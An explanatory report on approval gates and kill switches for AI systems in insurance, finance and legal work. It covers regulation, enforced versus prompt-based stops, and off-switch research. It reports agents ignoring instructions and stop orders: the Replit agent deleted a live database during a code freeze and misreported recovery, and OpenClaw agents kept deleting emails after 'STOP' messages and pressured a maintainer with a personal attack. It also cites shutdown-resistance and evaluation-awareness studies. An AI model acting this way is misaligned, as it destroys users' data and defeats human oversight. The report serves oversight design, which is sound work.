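# Human approval gates and kill switches for AI in healthcare, finance and legal work: how to enforce a stop, how to prove it, and where it fails

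## What approval gates and kill switches are

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where an individual output or action of an AI system waits for an authorised person to approve or reject it before it can take effect. A kill switch lets a person or an automatic rule halt or restrict a whole AI system while it is running, usually after somebody has noticed trouble. Both matter in hospitals, insurers, banks, trading firms and law firms, where a mistake by an AI system can deprive a patient of treatment, send money to the wrong account or put an invented precedent before a judge.

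### One denial letter

A doctor asks a health insurer to agree in advance to pay for a scan, a step insurers call prior authorization. The insurer's AI system compares the request with the patient's record and the coverage rules, classifies the scan as not medically necessary, and drafts a letter refusing to pay. The letter waits in a queue until a physician who works for the insurer opens it, reads the record, and approves or rejects the letter. The mailing system sends the letter only if the physician approves it.

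Such tools are already common. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers' AI tools often determine whether a patient meets the requirements, then write the recommendation and the correspondence. It cites a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 37% of large health insurers said they used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

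The draft letter is an output, which is anything the AI system produces for someone or something else to use, such as a score, a summary or a recommendation. Sending the letter is an action, which is a change that software makes outside the AI system. The release point is when an output takes effect in the world, such as when an order is signed, a payment is executed or a document is filed. Here, it is when the mailing system sends the letter.

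An AI system that only drafts has one output, so the physician has one thing to check. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions in other software. An agent at the same insurer might look up the record, write to the doctor for missing notes, update the claim file and send the letter. Each of those steps has its own release point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate these intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

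An action is easier to hold back than an output that people only read, because an action has to go through software that a builder can lock. Suppose the insurer's system also shows the physician a one-paragraph summary of the file ending in "criteria not met". That summary takes effect when the physician reads it, and rejecting it afterwards does not make the physician forget it. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries may give insurers' reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They recommend that a medical professional assess complex requests without an AI-curated summary, even if the insurer saves less time. A builder therefore has to gate this kind of output before anyone sees it, for instance by hiding the summary until the physician has recorded a judgement.

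### Sign-off before AI

Before California's legislators took up AI in insurance, state law already allowed only licensed physicians and other competent licensed professionals to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) kept that rule and added that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. A written denial to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

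Finance has a close counterpart. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires in its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* that a registered principal (a supervisor with the right FINRA qualification) approve most material that a firm sends to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The principal must approve the material before its first use, and the firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the date. The requirement applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft. Similarly, in American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion filed for a client, and the judge can sanction the signer.

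These rules give the patient, the investor or the court someone to hold to account. A physician can lose a licence and a principal can lose a registration, but software has neither. Sign-off also limited volume when people wrote the drafts, because drafting took longer than checking. With AI, drafting takes less time than checking, so more work waits for sign-off. In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed replacing the pre-use approval requirement with risk-based supervision, and named advances in generative AI among the developments behind the change. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026.

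### Approval, review, supervision, sampling and stopping

Writers on AI oversight usually classify these arrangements by where a person stands relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. These terms are widely used, but they don't specify what happens when the person does nothing, which is what a builder most needs to know.

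Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, redefine the categories by that fact. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. They call this a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the human can prevent, change or override it. They call this a switch. Their example is two adjacent levels on the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the insurer's physician goes home sick, a level 5 system sends no letters, while a level 6 system sends all of them.

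Applied to the denial letter, the main arrangements come out as follows.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What it can prevent | What it can only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | The letter stays in the queue | Any wrong letter that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Wrong letters that the reviewer approved |
| Review after the act | The letter has already gone | Repeats of the same mistake | Every wrong letter that the review finds |
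| Supervision with power to intervene | The letter goes out | Errors that the supervisor notices in time | Errors that the supervisor notices late |
| Sampling | Unread letters go out | Later errors of a kind that the sample exposes | Wrong letters already sent |
| Kill switch | The system keeps running | Letters the system would have sent after the stop | Letters sent before the stop |

Which row a design belongs in depends on whether the action waits for a person's approval, not on how much time passes. If the insurer holds each day's letters overnight and releases them only after a physician has gone through the batch, that is approval before the act. If the letters go out at once and the physician reads the log the next morning, that is review after the act, and the physician can change only how the system treats later patients.

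Sampling is a weak check when single errors matter. If an insurer sends 1,000 letters a week, 20 of them wrong, and a physician reads a random 5% after dispatch, the physician will see an average of one wrong letter a week, and none in roughly one week out of three. Sampling is suited to finding patterns, and FINRA's rule uses it for that purpose, providing for spot-checks of a firm's communications in addition to the principal's approval.

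Many products mix these arrangements. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe escalation triggers, in which an agent runs freely until a risk signal appears (sensitive data, an irreversible operation, low confidence) and then halts for a person. This design gates only the cases that set off the trigger, so its strength depends on the trigger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some mixture as unavoidable, because nobody can approve each action in a long chain, and advises matching the checkpoint to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For example, an insurer might let software grant plainly allowable requests, audit a sample of those approvals, and send every proposed denial to a physician.

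That advice depends mostly on reversibility, because the last column of the table assumes that repair is possible. An insurer can withdraw a denial letter, but the patient may have gone without the scan in the meantime. A bank may not get a payment back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval only after it has committed an irreversible act.

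An in-flight action is one that the AI system has already sent but that is not yet complete when someone uses the kill switch, such as a letter at the printing contractor or a payment instruction at the receiving bank. Stopping the system does not stop these actions, so somebody has to recall them or let them finish. A safe state is the condition the system is left in after a stop, chosen so that stopping does no further harm. For the insurer, the safe state is one in which new requests go straight to human reviewers, because requests left in a stopped queue could miss their legal deadlines. California allows five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat, and those limits still apply after someone has switched the software off.

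A kill switch can also trigger without a person. Zhou and colleagues list limits that production systems enforce on an agent from outside the model: a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout. Each stops the agent when it crosses a preset threshold.

### A promise to stop and an enforced stop

Suppose the insurer also has an agent that pays hospitals' invoices, and management wants a person to approve each payment. Management could write "ask before paying" into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any task. Or it could configure the payment system to reject any instruction without an approval record for that payee and amount. On an ordinary day the two methods look the same, because in both cases the agent prepares a payment, a clerk approves it, and the system sends the money.

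The line in the prompt is a behavioural promise, meaning that the insurer relies on the AI system to stop or ask because of its training or instructions. The check in the payment system is an enforced stop, meaning that something outside the AI system imposes it and it works whatever the AI system does. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls the prompt version "Pretty Please" enforcement. She attributes to it a well-known incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The next section covers the evidence on how and why such promises fail.

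An approval button on a screen does not show whether a firm has an enforced gate or only the agent's promise to ask. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Whether such approval is enforced depends on which component decides when to request it. If the agent decides, the clerk's button is only as reliable as the agent's promise, since an agent that fails to ask will pay without approval. Wang and colleagues write that relying on plain-language rules the agent applies to itself is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) argues that training a model to hesitate and making it easy for the model to ask are both useful, but that a last line of defence should not depend on the agent's cooperation,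 as both of these do.

An enforced stop needs an enforcement point, a component outside the AI system that every gated action must pass through and that alone can carry the action out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action *a* from a fixed list, with parameters *p* such as payee and amount. A checker that contains no language model then computes a function σ(*a*, *p*, *c*), where *c* is the context, including who is acting and with what permissions. The result is either allow or deny, and software executes the action only on allow. No text that the model produces can bring about a denied action, provided that the checker always gives the same answer to the same inputs, no action can go around it, and no language model takes part in the decision. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee,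 not a behavioral guarantee". The model may still propose a fraudulent payment or assert that the clerk has approved it, but the payment will not go through if the checker denies it.

Those conditions are hard to meet. An agent can bypass the checker if it holds a password that gives it another route to the bank. The checker must also fail closed, which means it refuses the action when an approval is missing, late or unreadable, or when the gate itself is broken.

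A sound design still includes some rules that the model is only instructed to follow. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for enforcement outside the model in high-stakes work but accepts that instructions in the prompt are enough for many routine, low-stakes interactions. Some rules also can't be written in an enforceable form. Baracaldo distinguishes how precisely a rule is defined from how firmly a mechanism can enforce it, and the first limits the second. A simple program can check the rule "No letter leaves without a physician's approval", but it can't check "No patient receives an unfair denial" because "unfair" isn't defined precisely enough.

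### What provable halting covers

A firm can prove something only about rules that can be checked. Provable halting means the firm can show, through proofs, tests and records, that no gated action happens without a valid approval and that a stop order takes effect within a stated time.

The claim about approvals is an invariant, a statement that must be true at every moment of every possible run. For the insurer, the invariant is that before any denial letter goes out, a person entitled to approve it has approved that same letter. One letter sent without such approval makes the claim false, even if, say, 99.8% of letters were approved.

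The claim about stopping includes a time limit. If an authorised person gives the stop order at time *t*, no new gated action begins after *t* + *D*, where *D* is a number the firm has fixed beforehand. Without *D*, there is little to test. Baum and Laux describe real-time oversight as the capacity to intervene immediately, which is adequate for sorting types of oversight but useless as a specification. A trading firm may need *D* in milliseconds, while an insurer that posts letters once a day could accept an hour. In-flight actions, which began before the order, need a separate commitment.

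Neither claim is about whether the letter is correct. A physician who approves a letter every few seconds without opening the file still satisfies the invariant. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without a review able to detect errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says a gate used this way supplies "no oversight at all". A conscientious physician can also go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them shows it is wrong. In both cases the patient is wrongly denied, yet the log shows a valid approval from a licensed professional, given before dispatch.

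## Why training or telling an AI system to stop does not guarantee that it stops

The insurer could try to make its invoice agent ask for approval without changing the payment system. It could choose a model trained to ask before risky steps, write "ask before paying" into the system prompt, or let the agent judge which payments look unusual. Each method makes the agent more likely to ask, but any of them can fail without anyone noticing until the money is gone.

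### How a behavioural promise lapses

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model tends to behave as its developer wants. This tendency is most reliable in situations that resemble the training examples, and it competes with other tendencies the developer rewarded, such as finishing the task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and none complied with a shutdown request in every scenario.

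A written instruction reaches the model as text, along with the user's request, the documents the agent has opened and the results of its earlier actions. The model computes its next output from all of that text, so the instruction makes compliance more likely but doesn't make any action impossible.

An instruction to stop can also disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, some agent software replaces the older text with a summary (called compaction), and the summary may leave out the instruction.

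An instruction that stays in view can still conflict with the task. Suppose the insurer's prompt also tells the agent to pay every invoice by its due date, and an invoice is due after the clerk who approves payments has gone home. The agent has to break one instruction or the other, and nothing outside the model determines which. The agent may also misread the rule. If a clerk answers "fine, go ahead" to one payment in the morning, the agent may treat every payment that day as approved. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where a firm would normally put such a rule, than when it was in the user's message.

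An agent that decides when to ask for approval must first recognise that a case is risky. Overman and Bayati (2025) model this arrangement in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asked and the human chose to oversee. If the agent chose to act, the action goes ahead even if the human was ready to intervene. They deliberately excluded forced intervention to study what leads an agent to defer, so in their model the agent "must voluntarily subject itself to oversight".

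### The Replit agent, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with Replit's AI agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and by his own account told the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave things alone. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

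No technical control enforced the freeze. SaaStr reports in its own account that the agent had direct access to the live data because the development and production versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin's team had not realised this. SaaStr adds that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, a claim that was easier to check. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the restore function, called rollback, had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the function.

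Nobody stopped this agent. Lemkin seems to have discovered the deletion after it was complete. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze and reported that the agent broke it seconds later. He also posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service.

Replit protected the live data by changing what the agent could reach. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the company had begun separating development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation page, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the original. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because it can delete a table or a column in the development database, and Replit carries such changes over to production when the user publishes the application. Replit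 first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since it would restrain the agent only while the user kept it in that mode.

### The OpenClaw agent, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct by chat message. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway.

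Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and "killed all the processes on the host", according to her later message, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Her chat messages had gone to the agent she was trying to stop, whereas killing a process is a command to the operating system, which ends the program regardless of what the model would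 have output next.

Yue's explanation is that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. That plausibly explains why the agent lost her original rule, but not why it continued after her stop messages, because those were the newest text in the conversation and compaction removes the oldest. The agent may not have read them until it had finished the commands already under way, or it may have read them and carried on; the published messages don't show which. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and had violated it, but her question had restated the rule, so the reply doesn't show that the agent had remembered it. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents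 the keys to her emails* she wondered whether she had missed one.

The agent then apologised and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting. This rule is another written instruction, which works only if the agent reads and follows it next time.

### How much a clean test record is worth

Yue had run the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without problems. A bank or hospital would test more systematically, but even a system that passes every test can still fail more often than people might expect.

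Let *p* be the probability that an agent skips a required approval on any one action. In *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were above this bound, more than 95% of such test programmes would have caught at least one failure. The table applies the formula to an agent that takes 10,000 gated actions a day.

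| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Skipped approvals the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| About 11 million | About 0.00003% | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The results also apply only to the version tested, so if the firm changes the model or rewrites the prompt, it has no strict basis for reusing the old count.

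The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as daily use. Three thousand small variations on one scenario are closer to one independent test than to 3,000. Yue's weeks of success all came from an inbox too small to trigger compaction, so they provided no evidence about a large inbox.

It is harder to make tests resemble ordinary use when the model can tell that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues name it as a weakness of existing shutdown evaluations. Suppose a model recognised 2,700 of the insurer's 3,000 tests and behaved well in them for that reason. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound on skipped approvals rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 100 a day. In practice the insurer would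 not know how many tests the model had recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind would not help.

### The off-switch game

An instruction might matter less if the system had its own reason to wait for approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) works out when it would. In the paper's model, a robot can bypass the human and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to maximise the action's value to the human, *U*, but is unsure what *U* is. The human knows *U*. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative.

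Writing E for the robot's expectation, acting at once is worth E[*U*], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the human lets through only the good cases. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad, because the human's decision provides information the robot lacks.

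For example, an insurer's agent might assign a payment a 0.6 probability of being correct, worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of being fraudulent, worth −10. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect judge has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the judge blocks every fraudulent payment.

Real clerks make mistakes. If the clerk errs at the same rate *e* on good and fraudulent payments, they approve a good payment with probability 1 − *e* and a fraudulent one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4.

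That threshold falls as the agent grows more confident. If the agent puts the probability of a good payment at *q*, where *q* is at least one half, the same algebra shows that it gains by deferring only while *e* < 1 − *q*, meaning that the clerk errs less often than the agent expects its own action to be wrong. An agent that is 99% sure that a payment is good would therefore have a reason to bypass a clerk with a 2% error rate.

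Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an agent with misplaced confidence has the same incentive to bypass the clerk as an agent that really is 99% accurate. A designer could make the agent less certain, but they show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for the people it serves.

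The result also depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that deferring can then be the worse choice even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

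| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and approving on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of 1 across all four cases. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that fully shares the human's goals does better by skipping some approvals.

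Reviewers in a hospital or bank often see less of the case than the AI system has processed. Garber and colleagues prove that the whole decision can safely be left to the human if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. Partial remedies are less reliable, and giving the human somewhat more information can even make the assistant defer less.

Both papers describe an agent that maximises the human's utility. Current training methods do not guarantee such an agent, and a firm cannot measure *q* or *e* in a language model to check whether it would wait.

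### Learners that do not learn to avoid interruption

A system that keeps learning while in use may also learn to avoid being stopped if it is stopped often. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although the human wanted the boxes from outside. In a worse case, a robot learns to disable its off button.

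Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as though no interruption would ever come again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, has this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, so an interruption that forces a different next action does not affect the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action was forced, so it adapts to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead.

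The proofs for these two methods need a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and rewards and learning rates must stay within set limits. The probability of interruption may only approach 1 over time, because an agent certain to be interrupted from the outset would explore too little. Even then, the guarantee covers only long-run behaviour, so the agent may behave badly along the way. A hospital's records system meets few of these conditions, since some mistakes made in it are irreversible.

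Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily have the same property. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards. More fundamentally, the theorems assume that the interruption works. In the formal model, an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action by force, so Orseau and Armstrong prove only that an agent need not learn to avoid a stop that already works.

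### What behavioural training is good for

A firm that enforces an approval gate should still want a well-trained model, because reviewers miss some errors. Suppose a clerk reviews every payment and catches nine out of ten bad ones. If the agent proposes 50 bad payments a week, five get through on average. If better training reduces the bad proposals to five a week, one gets through every two weeks on average, provided the clerk stays as alert when bad payments become rare.

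Training can also direct a reviewer's limited time to the steps that need it. Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one as the agent and the other in the human's role, on simulated tasks in which vague instructions created risks, such as executing a trade without confirming its details. The agent learned to ask, and the other model learned to oversee, mainly at the risky points, and safety violations fell. A firm could then leave minor, reversible actions to the agent's judgement and keep its enforced gates for actions where a mistake would be unacceptable.

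The insurer depends on its reviewers and the model's training to enforce rules too vague for a gate to check, such as the one against unfair denials. A gate also covers only the actions that somebody thought to put behind it. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The project's approval gate kept the code out, but no gate covered publishing articles about the reviewer, so only the agent's training could have prevented the attack.

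## Deciding which outputs and actions must wait for a person

Before building a gate, a firm has to list what its AI system can do and decide which of those outputs and actions must wait for a person. Sector rules settle a few of these choices, such as California's rule that only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Most laws that apply across sectors require that a person be able to step in, or take a real part in decisions about individuals, but leave the firm to choose where its gates go.

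### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The Act splits those duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A hospital that buys triage software is a deployer, and the company that makes the software is the provider. Article 14, on human oversight, mainly concerns the provider. Its current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

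Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the instructions require a reviewer to read the file, approving cases unread is arguably such misuse, so a provider should not assume that reviewers will be diligent.

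Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, triage software might come with a stop control, while the hospital supplies the nurse who monitors the software.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

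- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

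Nothing on this list requires an output to wait for approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, either a switch or a gate can satisfy Article 14. Triage software may comply if it reorders the patient queue immediately and lets a nurse change the order, or if it waits for the nurse to approve the new order. The argument for a gate is strongest where an output takes effect immediately and can't be undone, because the power to override is little use to someone who sees the output afterwards.

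The item on automation bias requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the tendency, and sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. A provider might try to meet it with training material and an on-screen warning.

The stop provision also leaves the firm to choose *D*, the time within which a stop must take effect, and to define a safe state for its system. A stop message that the AI system can ignore, like the ones Summer Yue typed to her agent, would be hard to defend as a procedure that brings the system to a halt.

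Only paragraph 5 contains a true approval gate. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a person by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply when a bank compares a customer's selfie with their passport, because that only confirms that the customer is who they claim to be.

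### What the firm using the system must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. Otherwise the deployer is free to organise its own staff.

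Deployers need a kill switch to meet one of their duties under Article 26. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital can suspend the software safely only if it can still sort patients without it, so it needs a manual process and people who remember how to run it.

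Article 27 also requires banks that use AI to score consumers' credit, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must include how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify the authority of the results. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do the same for most listed high-risk systems.

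A firm can also become a provider without intending to. If a bank sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the bank then takes on the provider's duties, including the design requirements in Article 14.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an independent body must assess under EU product law before sale. This can include software that counts as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on the closed list in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that list with examples. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

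| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk under these headings |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring a person who wants a consumer loan or mortgage | Detecting fraud, valuing collateral, checking companies' credit |
| Insurance | Assessing risk or setting premiums for life and health cover | Handling health insurance claims, car and home insurance |
| Health | Triage of emergency patients, eligibility for public healthcare, medical devices that need independent assessment | Finding people who may need preventive care, if the result does not affect their access to it |
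| Justice | Helping a court to research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar work in alternative dispute resolution | Tools for the parties and their lawyers, transcripts of hearings |

Annex III does not list supplier payments or securities trading, so Article 14 does not apply to the insurer's invoice agent. It usually does not apply to a law firm's drafting and research tools either, because the firm acts for a party and not on behalf of the court. But the firm's software for filtering job applicants would be high-risk, because Annex III lists recruitment.

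The denial letter is harder to classify. The draft guidelines exclude software that checks whether a private health insurance claim is valid under the policy, but include software that evaluates a patient's eligibility for healthcare if it is used by or for a public authority. If a public scheme and a private insurer both refused the same scan, Article 14 might therefore apply only to the public scheme's software. Even the exclusion for the private insurer is uncertain, because a request for approval before treatment is not quite a claim.

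A system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This exemption, in Article 6(3), covers narrow procedural tasks, improving work that a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparatory tasks. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document the assessment and register the system.

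To decide if a task is preparatory, the European Commission looks at whether the software evaluates the particular case. Software that gives an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about one applicant's eligibility is not, even if the official remains responsible for the decision.

The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits, if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. Mello and colleagues' worry that summaries may sway reviewers applies here too. A good summary also gives a busy official less reason to open the reports.

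A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding an approval gate. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the duty of oversight follows from high-risk status. Splitting the work among several modules or agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because the draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

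None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (regulation of 8 July 2026) postponed them. Duties for systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, and the Commission may limit the oversight requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

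Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Cobalt, a law firm, points out that the regulation doesn't say how large a change must be to count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The postponement was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Until the others are published, providers have no official benchmark for an adequate stop control.

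### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers far more software than the high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the refusal of a loan.

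Article 22 has three exceptions. A firm may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

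Whether GDPR Article 22 applies depends on what the human does, unlike the AI Act's high-risk classification. If a bank employee makes the decision after real consideration, it is not solely automated, so a genuine approval gate can take a decision out of Article 22. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

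The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the limits of that escape in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

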